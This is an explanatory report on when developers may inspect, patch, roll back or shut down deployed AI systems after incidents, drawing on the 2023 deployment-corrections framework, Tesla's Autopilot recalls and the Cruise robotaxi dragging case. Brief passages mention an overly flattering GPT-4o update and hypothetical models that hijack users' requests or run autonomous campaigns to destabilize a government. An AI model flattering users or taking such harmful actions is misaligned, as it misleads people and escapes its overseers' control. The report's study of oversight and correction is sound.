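# When developers may patch, disable or inspect deployed AI systems after an incident

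## What developers can do remotely, and what makes it legitimate

Developers, the companies that build AI systems, can often inspect and change those systems remotely after people start using them. They can read logs, send new software, restore an earlier version, cut off a user or turn the whole system off. These remote interventions often follow an incident in which the system caused harm or came close to it. A single intervention can affect every customer. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, without customers having to install or agree to anything (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Customers inside the United States also lost access,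 according to Siddiqui (2026) in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*.

### From reading logs to switching off

The mildest intervention is for the developer to read the system's logs, which leaves the system unchanged. A chatbot's logs contain what users typed, what the model answered and which outside tools it called. A car's logs contain what the sensors detected and how the software responded. Inspection doesn't disrupt the service, and users usually cannot tell that it has happened, but it can still harm them, since they may have typed things they would tell no one else.

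A patch changes one part of the system. In ordinary software, engineers correct some lines of code. With a language model, they may rewrite the instructions it receives before each conversation, add a filter that checks its answers, or train it further. A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. It is quick because the earlier version already exists and has a track record, but it also loses the newer version's improvements.

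The developer can also restrict a feature, for instance by switching off web browsing or capping the number of requests a customer may send in an hour. It can also route a user's message to a different model from the one the user chose. Users can easily miss this change because the screen looks the same.

An account-level intervention is a warning, restriction or ban that applies to one user or customer and leaves the system unchanged for others. Some customers are deployers, meaning businesses or public bodies that use the developer's system in their own work or products. Banning a deployer also cuts off everyone it serves. Disabling the system cuts off all users and deployers at once.

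This ranking is based on how much stops working and for how many people. It is rough, because a person whose livelihood depends on one account may suffer more from a ban than millions of users do from losing a feature.

### Where the system runs

Which of these steps a developer can take depends on where the system runs. A hosted model runs on servers, and people reach it over the internet through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests. When the developer changes the copy on the servers, every later request goes to the changed model, so a fix reaches everyone at once, even if it is faulty.

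Sometimes a company other than the developer runs the servers and has its own controls. Google's cloud platform Vertex AI, for example, has special terms for granting and revoking access to certain powerful models, including Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, recommends that such a platform document its procedures for slowing access when misuse appears, suspending a particular customer under stated conditions, retiring a model version on a timetable with notice to customers, and closing the platform in a catastrophe. The survey rates these controls as ready for use against ordinary misuse but weaker against people who can retrain the model for their own ends.

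A car or household device holds its own copy of the software. The developer can send new software wirelessly, in what is called an over-the-air update, but nothing changes until the device receives and installs it. A car parked out of signal range keeps the old version, and a car whose owner has put off the installation may too. The developer can read the records the device has sent back, but the rest stay on the device, where a crash or an overwrite can destroy them. Cars are also subject to safety law, under which a remote repair may count as a recall, a formal declaration of a defect with notice to the regulator and owners.

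When a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with a copy can run it on a machine the developer cannot access. The developer can take down the download page and offer a corrected version, but it cannot recall existing copies, read their logs or ban their users. The same limits apply if someone steals the weights of a hosted model.

### The 2023 framework

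In *Deployment corrections* (September 2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out what the developer of a hosted model should be ready to do once the model is in use. They took their method from cybersecurity, where companies assume that some attacks will succeed and plan how to respond. They argued that tests before release will miss some dangers and that others appear only later, when users find new ways to extend a model.

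Their "deployment corrections" fall into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. Each group includes several options. User restrictions include blocklists, and allowlists that keep chosen customers connected when everyone else loses access. Shutdown can mean taking a model off the market, cutting the power, destroying the model, or imposing a moratorium until an independent review approves the model's return.

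Having many options lets a developer avoid the most sweeping one when a narrower one is enough. In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises the number of requests customers may send per hour, and users find that they can now build autonomous agents that work for long stretches. Some of these agents run a campaign to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and emails those affected. It lifts the cap some months later, after identifying the attackers and putting closer tracking in place.

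Developers handle such a decision in four stages. In preparation, the developer sets thresholds for action, names who decides, writes the right to intervene into its contracts, and agrees with safety-critical customers on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. During monitoring and analysis, staff sort real incidents from false alarms. In execution, the developer first alerts the authorities and estimates the severity, then takes initial steps to stop the harm from continuing (containment) and repairs the underlying fault. It also needs to test the repair, which can fail or break something else. In recovery and follow-up, the developer decides whether the model should return, preferably after outsiders have tested it, and works out why the original checks missed the problem. It also notifies customers, safety-critical ones first, and considers refunds.

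O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to hesitate before taking these steps. Withdrawing a model breaks the products that other companies have built on it. Customers may leave for a less cautious competitor, and they may sue if the contract does not allow the withdrawal. An openly released model may soon offer the same dangerous capability anyway. The reluctance should grow as more people depend on the models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that other companies had not had time to build much on either.

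The framework has gaps that matter for smaller incidents. It addresses catastrophes on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order, and it describes the people affected by an intervention mostly as customers who may complain or leave. They get notice and perhaps a refund, but no appeal. The steps listed under the four stages also omit preserving evidence, although the search for a root cause depends on it. One of the shutdown options, decommissioning, can involve deleting the data associated with the model.

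### What developers have adopted since

Developers have built much of the technology needed to intervene remotely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI reported that it could roll back a model worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use. It said it had used the rollback within the past year to withdraw an overly flattering update to its model GPT-4o. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported that it could return to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this. It also reported a live emergency drill, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. These are the companies' own questionnaire answers, though the GPT-4o rollback was public. The same survey found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google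 DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

Since then, the law has required developers to make some of their planning public. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its framework under the Act covers its response to safety incidents. In Europe, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to reporting serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and to keeping the documentation for at least five years.

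The published plans are firmer about reporting to governments than about anything owed to users. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) commits the company to investigating critical incidents and reporting them to the authorities where the law requires it. Most other steps are optional: xAI "may" revoke the accounts involved, "may" shut a system down until it has a more targeted response, and "may" hold a post-mortem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a fuller sequence: staff rate the severity of an incident, contain it, determine its cause and scope, and decide whether to report it. The incident section does not commit OpenAI to telling users, reversing a step that proves mistaken, or preserving evidence beyond the information gathered for that report. OpenAI's separate incident response plan, which the framework only outlines, may go further. Google's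 *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) discusses incident response in general terms, mainly as something to learn from.

Vague triggers are an older complaint. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to roll a model back after misuse and, as a last resort, to remove it from the market, then raises the question of what would trigger these steps. If the company has not settled this in advance, it has to decide under pressure, facing the disincentives that O'Brien and colleagues describe. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still calls current practice "fragmented and sometimes improvised".

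### Three meanings of "legitimate"

People who argue over whether a shutdown was legitimate may mean different things by the word. It can mean lawful, in that a statute, a contract or an official order allows the step. It can mean justified, in that the developer had good reasons given what it knew at the time. It can also mean that those affected could reasonably live with the decision even if they lost something by it, perhaps because they had warning, a substitute, or someone to complain to.

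The order of June 2026 shows how these meanings can differ. Anthropic had legal grounds to act because it had to obey a government directive, but it did not think the step was justified. As Anthropic understood it, the government was worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic had watched a demonstration in which the method was used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government's letter did not give details of its concern, so outsiders could hardly judge between the two views. Customers abruptly lost two models over a dispute they had no part in.

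A developer that searches private conversations to trace a real threat may have excellent reasons and still break privacy law. A contract that lets a developer disable a device at any time may make the shutdown lawful, but legal critics of the practice doubt that people who depend on the device have accepted that risk by clicking through the terms.

### Five questions to ask of an intervention

Five questions make these meanings of "legitimate" specific enough to test. Who had the authority to act? Was the step necessary and proportionate to the danger? Did the developer keep the evidence? Did the people affected get notice and a choice? Could anyone review the step and undo it?

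A developer's authority to intervene comes from law, a contract or an order, but someone inside the company must also have the authority to act when an incident happens. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that hijacks other users' requests in the early hours of the morning, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the night team consults the response plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone. If the company had not decided beforehand who could do this, the team might have waited until morning, or an employee without authority might have acted. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how to divide such authority in practice.

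Proportionality means taking the smallest step that will stop the harm. The developer usually has to choose that step before it knows the cause, and even the smallest effective step can be a large one. In another of the scenarios, a company considers keeping a model available to approved customers while it deals with an attack, realizes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, and withdraws the model from everyone. The developer also has to weigh the harm that intervening would do. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths. For power grids and similar infrastructure, *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in that field, therefore recommends combining quarantine of the faulty system with manual fallback and continued service. Whoever designs the surrounding system is partly responsible for making safe intervention possible. *Exploring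 Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a requirement that no dependency on an AI system may prevent its safe rollback or emergency shutdown.

Preserving evidence matters because the developer often holds nearly all of it and may be at fault. Injured people, regulators and courts need to know which version was running, with what settings and instructions, and what it did. Most of this can be learned from a system snapshot, a saved copy of these details as they stood at the incident. A developer commits spoliation if it destroys such records, or fails to keep them when it had a duty to. The EU's AI Act also restricts changes to a high-risk system before the developer has informed the authorities, if those changes could spoil a later inquiry into the incident's cause.

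Users who are not told about an intervention cannot switch to a substitute, recheck work they did with a faulty version, or object. But there can be decent reasons to delay telling them. O'Brien and colleagues note that a security team tracing an attacker may want to keep the attacker unaware of it for a while. There are also limits to how much choice users should have, since an owner who declines a repair to a car's driving software also decides for everyone else on the road. Even in these cases, developers can explain afterwards what they did.

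Review matters because developers make mistakes, often when acting quickly on little information. The case for a second opinion before acting is strongest for steps that may be permanent, such as deleting weights or logs, and weaker for steps that are easy to reverse, such as an account suspension or a rollback. Some review of account bans already exists. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic publishes how many accounts it has banned and how many appeals it has processed.

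Responding promptly and sufficiently can conflict with preserving evidence. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early-stage proposal, would devote the first six hours to preserving evidence before anyone interprets it. O'Brien and colleagues describe the same period as a race to eliminate the cause. The developer of a hosted model can often respond quickly and preserve evidence by taking the model out of service and keeping a copy of the version, settings and logs. The conflict is sharper when an update overwrites the software that was driving a car at the time of a crash, or when stopping an agent wipes its working memory. If people are still in danger, stopping the harm should come first. This justifies losing only the evidence that cannot be saved while stopping the harm, and it does not justify deleting logs once the danger has passed.

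## Tesla's Autopilot updates: when a remote repair counts as a recall

In late September 2021, Tesla sent some of its cars an over-the-air update to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to help them detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark. After the update, a car that detected these lights while Autopilot was on would alert the driver and change its speed. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary.

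The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had already opened an investigation into Autopilot in August, after Teslas using it hit emergency vehicles stopped on highways with their warning lights on. According to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*, the investigation covered 765,000 cars, almost everything Tesla had sold in the United States since the 2014 model year. It included a dozen crashes, which had injured 17 people and killed one.

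If the update worked, it protected people at the roadside, and few would have wanted Tesla to withhold it. But Tesla had not declared a recall, and NHTSA wanted to know whether the company had repaired a safety defect without reporting it while the agency was investigating that defect.

### The letter of October 2021

In a letter to Tesla on 12 October, NHTSA (2021) claimed that the law requires a manufacturer to file a recall notice when it uses an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The notice is due within five working days of when the manufacturer knew, or should have known, of the defect. If Tesla's September update mitigated such a defect, the company had already missed the deadline.

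NHTSA demanded the records it needed to decide whether the update had repaired a defect. Tesla had to supply a chronology of the events and internal studies behind the update, including the field incidents that had motivated it. It had to list every release, even those that ran only in "shadow mode", where software runs in the background without controlling the car. It also had to explain how it had chosen which cars got the update and why some cars could not accept it.

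Tesla also had to assess, for each crash under investigation, whether the update would have changed the timing or the outcome. If Tesla found that the new software would have prevented the crashes, it could hardly describe the update as a routine improvement, but if it found no difference, the update had not solved the problem. The company also had to state whether it intended to file a recall and, if not, give its technical or legal reasons.

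Tesla had until 1 November to reply to the letter. If it failed to answer promptly and fully, it could be fined up to $22,992 per violation per day, to a maximum of more than $114 million. Press reports mentioned that maximum, but it was not a penalty for the missing recall.

NHTSA also worried that Tesla was keeping safety information from it through nondisclosure agreements, which Tesla had required of drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software. In a separate order, NHTSA demanded sworn answers about the agreements, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices*. NHTSA learns of many defects from drivers' complaints, so it had good reason to object when Tesla asked those drivers to keep quiet.

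Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes two years of information requests and meetings during the investigation but mentions no recall for the emergency-light update. NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage, an engineering analysis, in June 2022. In December 2023, 26 months after the letter, Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars. By then the investigation had turned to the broader question of whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers paying attention.

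### How the recall duty works

A recall under US law begins with a defect. In remarks to a forum on automated vehicles, the head of NHTSA described the agency's power over defects in "design, construction, or performance" that pose an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA can act on them even when no specific federal standard applies to the technology. That power matters for driving software because existing standards assume a human driver. The brake rules, for example, measure stopping distance after a certain force on a physical pedal.

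Software can be defective in this sense even when it works as its maker intended. In October 2020, Tesla gave some owners a version of its Full Self-Driving software that had not malfunctioned when it rolled through a stop without halting completely, because it was designed to be able to do so. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) records that the company met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss this function, and decided the day after the second meeting to recall it and switch it off. A recall of the same software in February 2023 also concerned the way it drove. InsideEVs quotes NHTSA's conclusion that software increases the risk of a crash if it breaks speed limits or crosses intersections unlawfully or unpredictably.

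A manufacturer has five working days to notify NHTSA once it knows, or should have known, of a defect. The words "should have known" are meant to stop a company from postponing the deadline by not looking for defects. In practice, a manufacturer that disputes the defect can argue for years without naming a date from which to count the five days. Tesla's recall reports give the day it "determined" to hold a recall, and it filed the 2023 report exactly five working days after that date. NHTSA had opened its investigation more than two years earlier.

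NHTSA can force a manufacturer to issue a recall. In January 2021, it asked Tesla to recall about 135,000 cars whose touchscreens could go dark, disabling the backup camera and the windshield defrosting controls. Tesla refused. It agreed a month later, after NHTSA had begun preparing a public hearing and court action, but still maintained that there was no danger.

The manufacturer must also tell its dealers, write to every owner within 60 days of filing its notice with NHTSA, and pay for the repair. It doesn't need NHTSA's permission to send an update and can send one before filing the notice, so the duty to report gives it no reason to leave a dangerous version running.

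Even after a car has installed the update, a recall is useful partly because it creates a public record of what was wrong and which cars were affected. Anyone buying a used car can enter its identification number on NHTSA's website and see its outstanding safety recalls. The lookup omits manufacturers' customer-service campaigns and other non-safety programmes, according to an NHTSA guide for the public (2026). If a manufacturer has repaired a defect without declaring it, a buyer cannot learn from the lookup that a particular car missed the repair.

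The recall also puts the repair under NHTSA's supervision. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* describes how the agency monitors and verifies the recall notices and the remedy, and publishes figures on them. The manufacturer alone decides which cars need an ordinary update and whether it works, but in a recall it must report to NHTSA every quarter how many cars it has repaired. NHTSA can open an inquiry if the repair seems inadequate.

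### Beta 10.3: a withdrawal in one weekend

Eleven days after NHTSA's letter, Tesla introduced a new fault through one over-the-air update and fixed it with another. The faulty update was version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta, test software that extended Autosteer to city streets. Despite its name, the software required the driver to supervise the car.

According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the new version could break the connection between two chips in the car when it woke from a parked mode in which one of them sleeps to save power. The neural networks that interpret the camera images then ran less consistently and could calculate a negative speed for nearby vehicles. The car gave false collision warnings or braked hard for no reason, and the braking put it at risk of being hit from behind.

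Tesla released the update late on Saturday 23 October and began receiving complaints on Sunday morning. Within hours it had cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars it switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to an earlier version, or did both. By Sunday evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably, had found the cause, and had written a fix. They tested the fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, turning the safety features back on in each car that installed it. Tesla decided to declare a recall on Tuesday and filed the report on Friday.

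Tesla contained the problem first and dealt with the cause afterwards, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. But containment meant turning off automatic emergency braking, which prevents crashes, in cars whose drivers might have been counting on it. This was probably the right choice for a day or so, since a car that brakes without cause on a highway endangers the people behind it, and a driver can still brake by foot. It would have been harder to defend if the correction had taken months. Drivers also needed to know that the feature was off. Tesla's report does not mention any message to them that Sunday, and the company scheduled the formal letters to owners for 28 December, nine weeks after the repair.

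Tesla reproduced the fault before replacing the software, so it knew what it was repairing and could show that the new version no longer had the problem. It used its release records to identify the cars involved, initially counting 11,704. In its amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed that December, Tesla raised the number to 11,728 and added that it had received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes or injuries.

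When Tesla filed the first report, all but 17 of the cars had the correction, and by 12 November all of them did. The recall still informed the public, because it required Tesla to file the cause, the number of cars and an hour-by-hour account of its response. Without it, the public would have known only about what The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* describes as a swift rollback after harsh criticism from drivers.

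### The recall of two million cars

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot had meanwhile grown well beyond crashes into parked emergency vehicles. Its staff reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, NHTSA set aside 489 of them because it had too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not on, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The remaining 467 crashes had killed 14 people and injured 54.

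The largest group consisted of 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, a person or an object in its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that, to judge whether the driver could have reacted, the staff used video, data recorders and logs to work out when the hazard would have become visible to someone watching the road. They had enough data to do this for 109 crashes. In 59 of these, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 for at least ten. The staff could also tell from the recorders and logs how the driver had responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver had not braked or had braked less than a second before the crash.

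In one of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla at highway speed struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. In March 2023, another Tesla hit and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in time to avoid the Virginia crash, and to avoid the North Carolina crash or make it less severe.

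NHTSA blamed these crashes on the combination of a capable system and weak checks on the driver supervising it. The drivers had agreed to pay attention, and they had satisfied Autopilot's own checks on their attention. When NHTSA compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems, it found Tesla an outlier. The other systems it tested let a driver steer for a moment and then resumed keeping the lane, whereas Autosteer resisted the driver's hands and then switched off, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving. The name Autopilot also suggested that the car needed no supervision. NHTSA called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

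NHTSA staff presented these conclusions to Tesla in meetings from October to December 2023. They expected a recall, and Tesla proposed over-the-air changes as the remedy. Tesla filed the recall on 12 December for 2,031,220 cars. The recall was officially voluntary, and Tesla said it was acting to resolve the investigation while "not concurring with the agency's analysis". NHTSA later wrote that its findings aligned with Tesla's conclusion. Both statements can be accurate only in a narrow sense, because Tesla accepted little more than that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient" to prevent misuse in some circumstances.

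The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- an optional new way to switch Autopilot on, with a single pull of the control stalk
- stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic lights or stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot comes on
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore the warnings
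- larger and higher-placed warnings on the screens of two models

The suspension is an account-level intervention. None of the five parts confined Autopilot to the highways Tesla had designed it for. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot issue binding rules, had already recommended limiting the system to places where it could operate safely. Tesla instead chose to watch drivers more closely when they used Autopilot outside those highways.

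Tesla's remote repair reached nearly 99% of the recalled cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 repaired cars in the first quarterly figures, for early 2024, and 2,007,492 by the end of 2025. When owners have to visit a dealer, far fewer complete the repair. In figures from NHTSA (2018), the average completion rate was 76% for cars one to five years old at the time of the recall and 56% for those six to ten years old. Two years on, 23,728 Teslas still had not received the Autopilot remedy, which the public knows only because the law requires repairs to be counted.

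### Whether the remedy worked

High completion figures show that cars received the software, but they don't measure whether it fixed the problem. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot and opened an inquiry into the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons for the inquiry: crashes in cars that already had the new software, the results of the agency's own tests, a part of the remedy that drivers could refuse or undo, and further updates that Tesla had sent outside the recall.

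It had found 20 crashes in repaired cars, none with a recorded injury or death. These crashes fell into the same three groups as the earlier ones.

| Type of crash | Before the recall (2018 to August 2023) | With the remedy installed (to April 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 9 |
| Car lost its grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 | 6 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer without meaning to | 111 | 5 |
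| Total | 467 | 20 |

The proportions are almost identical before and after, as one would expect if the remedy had no effect on any particular type, but 20 crashes are too few to be strong evidence. The totals are no more reliable as evidence that the remedy worked. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types in the last year it analysed, about 18 a month, so 20 in a little over four months would be a large fall. But the later count was preliminary, the remedy reached cars gradually, and Tesla never learns of some crashes because of gaps in the data its cars send back. NHTSA needed to know how far people had driven with Autopilot on, with and without the remedy, so it asked Tesla for the weekly mileage.

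NHTSA's research centre tested the remedy more directly. It covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference between when the warnings began before the remedy and when they began after it. This was only one condition, but it is relevant because the remedy was meant to get inattentive drivers looking at the road again.

The optional part was a new way to switch on Autopilot, by pulling the stalk once instead of twice. Under the old method, if the driver turned the wheel hard enough to override Autosteer, the steering assistance stopped but cruise control maintained the car's speed. A driver who had not noticed might wait for the car to steer. NHTSA had linked 111 crashes to this confusion, and in almost all the cases it studied in detail, the crash came less than five seconds after the override. When Autopilot is switched on with a single pull, overriding the steering switches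 off both features, so the car slows noticeably and the driver can tell that something has changed.

On cars already on the road, Tesla left the single pull off by default. Drivers had to find it in a menu and could turn it off again later, even while driving, as NHTSA's testers confirmed. NHTSA asked for the company's reasoning and for weekly counts of cars with the feature on and off. Tesla may have wanted to spare drivers the mistakes people can make when a control they have used for years changes overnight. But a defect remedy that most owners may never find protects few of them, and it does nothing for other people on the road, who had no say in the setting. Tesla could have made the single pull the default and let drivers opt out, which would have preserved the choice and protected those who never open the menu.

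NHTSA raised a further concern under the heading "remedy permanence". After the recall, Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that begins when a driver turns Autopilot on, and the period over which it samples the driver's behaviour. Unlike a replaced part, a software remedy can change with the next update, and the manufacturer can weaken it as easily as it installed it. NHTSA therefore asked for every later change to the remedy and the reason for it. For each new crash, it also asked which software the car was running and whether the remedy was installed. Tesla could answer only if it had kept a record of the software versions on each car, so supervising a remote repair depends on the same records as investigating a crash.

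Tesla also sent updates outside the recall, which revived the 2021 dispute over whether a remote repair counts as a recall. One update was meant to reduce crashes on wet roads, and another to reduce high-speed crashes in turning lanes. NHTSA had pointed out both problems to Tesla before the recall. Loss of grip accounted for 145 of the 467 crashes, yet none of the remedy's five parts dealt specifically with it. In May 2024, NHTSA asked why Tesla had left these updates out of the recall and whether it intended to file a recall for them. If not, Tesla had to give its technical or legal basis, the same demand NHTSA had made about the emergency lights.

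Tesla's answers were due on 1 July 2024. More than two years later, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. So even when a recall gives the regulator the right to check a remedy, owners may not learn promptly whether it works.

### The quarrel over the word

In a February 2023 post on Twitter, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the word "recall" anachronistic for an over-the-air update. The cars stay with their owners, most of whom need to do nothing, and a car may have had the new software for weeks by the time the letter comes. A headline about two million recalled cars suggests two million trips to a garage. Owners who keep getting letters about repairs they already have may also stop reading them, and miss the one that asks them to bring the car in.

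A recall has always been mainly a declaration to owners and a public authority that a product was unsafe, with a duty to fix it. How the repair reaches the car does not affect whether a buyer should know about the defect, whether the maker has found every affected car, or whether the remedy works. The inquiry into the Autopilot remedy exists because Tesla issued a recall. If Tesla had sent the same five changes as an ordinary update, nobody outside the company would have had a list of promised improvements to test.

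The critics have a reasonable point about the word "recall", since a law could call these events "safety defect notices" and lose nothing of value. Their objection to the duties a recall imposes is much weaker. The Beta 10.3 recall did not delay the repair, because Tesla had already sent it. The extra work consisted of a report, notices to dealers and letters to owners.

A more serious difficulty is deciding which updates the duty covers. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, told reporters in 2021 that every company was now at risk whenever it sent an update, because NHTSA might come back weeks later and call it a "stealth recall". A company that fears this may hold back small safety improvements, or describe them so vaguely that owners cannot tell what changed. Requiring a recall for every improvement would make this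 problem worse, and owners would be more likely to miss important notices among trivial ones.

Under the legal test, an update counts as a recall only when it mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and many updates make a reasonably safe car a little safer. But the manufacturer makes the first judgment, with its own interests at stake, and borderline cases are hard to judge. During 2025, Tesla sent six updates while NHTSA was investigating Summon, a feature that moves a parked car towards its owner. The news site Electrek reports that some of them improved the car's ability to detect when snow had blocked its cameras, after at least two collisions with parked vehicles. Tesla did not wait for NHTSA to order a recall, and the agency listed the updates in the document that closed its investigation. Low-speed damage in a car park is much less serious than a fatal highway crash, and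 it is reasonable for the severity of the harm to affect whether a repair needs a formal declaration. A useful rule would make the company record, at the time, what prompted each safety-related update and why it did or did not consider the fault a defect. NHTSA had to ask for this information afterwards.

China's 2025 rules expressly prohibit using over-the-air updates to hide defects. NHTSA reaches a similar result through a general duty to report defects, which it has applied to wireless repairs. An express prohibition gives manufacturers clearer warning and makes it harder for them to argue that the law was not meant to cover software. In unclear cases, though, someone still has to decide whether an update hid a defect or merely improved the car.

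### NHTSA's 2026 review

NHTSA is reconsidering how recalls should work, but not whether over-the-air repairs count as recalls. It held a summit called RecallsNext in November 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革* (2026) that NHTSA regulates over-the-air recalls the same way as those that need a dealer visit, and is exploring more flexibility in how manufacturers notify owners. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that wireless remedies usually have high completion rates. About four in ten owners give inconvenience as a main reason for not getting a recall repair done, and a wireless remedy removes most of that inconvenience.

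Flexible notice would answer the strongest part of the objection to recalls. A message on the car's screen on the day of the update would have informed the drivers of Beta 10.3 better than a letter nine weeks later. But a driver may dismiss a screen message at a traffic light, or may not be the car's owner. NHTSA's *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification*, open for comment until March 2025, had already proposed adding electronic notices while keeping first-class mail. Using both seems sensible, at least until there is evidence that owners read the electronic notices.

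Other measures are for cars that can't be updated wirelessly. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *NHTSA funding could help truck owners catch safety recalls sooner*, reports that on 5 November NHTSA announced $1.5 million to help states improve their recall notices. The plan is for more states to include recall information in registration renewal reminders. Morrison said that notices from state motor vehicle departments sometimes produce two to three times the repair rate of manufacturers' notices alone. NHTSA has also introduced a tool that lets dealers and fleet operators check up to 100 vehicles at once.

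The agency invited public comments until 5 December 2026. The summit also covered how over-the-air recalls should apply to automated vehicles. Notifying owners may lose much of its purpose for these vehicles, because a robotaxi company that runs its own fleet would be sending the notice to itself.

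## Cruise and Waymo: when the developer runs the fleet itself

A robotaxi company usually owns its cars, writes their software and decides where they may drive. It can update the whole fleet or take it off the road without asking customers or depriving them of something they bought. That makes a robotaxi fleet the easiest case for a developer's authority to intervene. When Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026, it sent no owner letters because it owned every car, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

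The company still has duties to its passengers, who cannot steer the cars, and to the pedestrians and other drivers who share the street with them. It also has duties to regulators, who depend on it for much of what they know about a crash. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) oversees vehicle safety, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) is responsible for passenger safety (CPUC, 2024). NHTSA handles defects nationally.

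Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), had full control of its fleet in October 2023. Three weeks after one of its cars was involved in a collision in San Francisco, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, partly because of the car's behavior and partly because Cruise had not disclosed that behavior to the agency.

### The collision and the dragging

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with no passenger inside. The Cruise car began to react a quarter of a second before it reached her, hit her at nearly 19 miles an hour and ran over her. It stopped, then almost immediately started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

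Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause, and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise published both reports in its *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024).

Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on. So the main fault in Cruise's software was what it made the car do after the collision.

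Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had only the woman's raised leg in view. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but instead it tried to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its digital map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car finally stopped when the software detected a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels and treated it as a malfunction. After the impact, the software never classified the woman underneath as a person.

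### What each agency saw and heard

The car had recorded all of this. Cruise had a 14-second video within minutes, but the clip ended before the dragging. Police could have impounded the car, but they let Cruise take it back to its premises in exchange for a copy of that clip. In aviation, rules on preserving wreckage generally limit what an operator may do at this point. Cruise kept the data, and Exponent later studied it frame by frame, but for the first hours only Cruise could find out what had happened.

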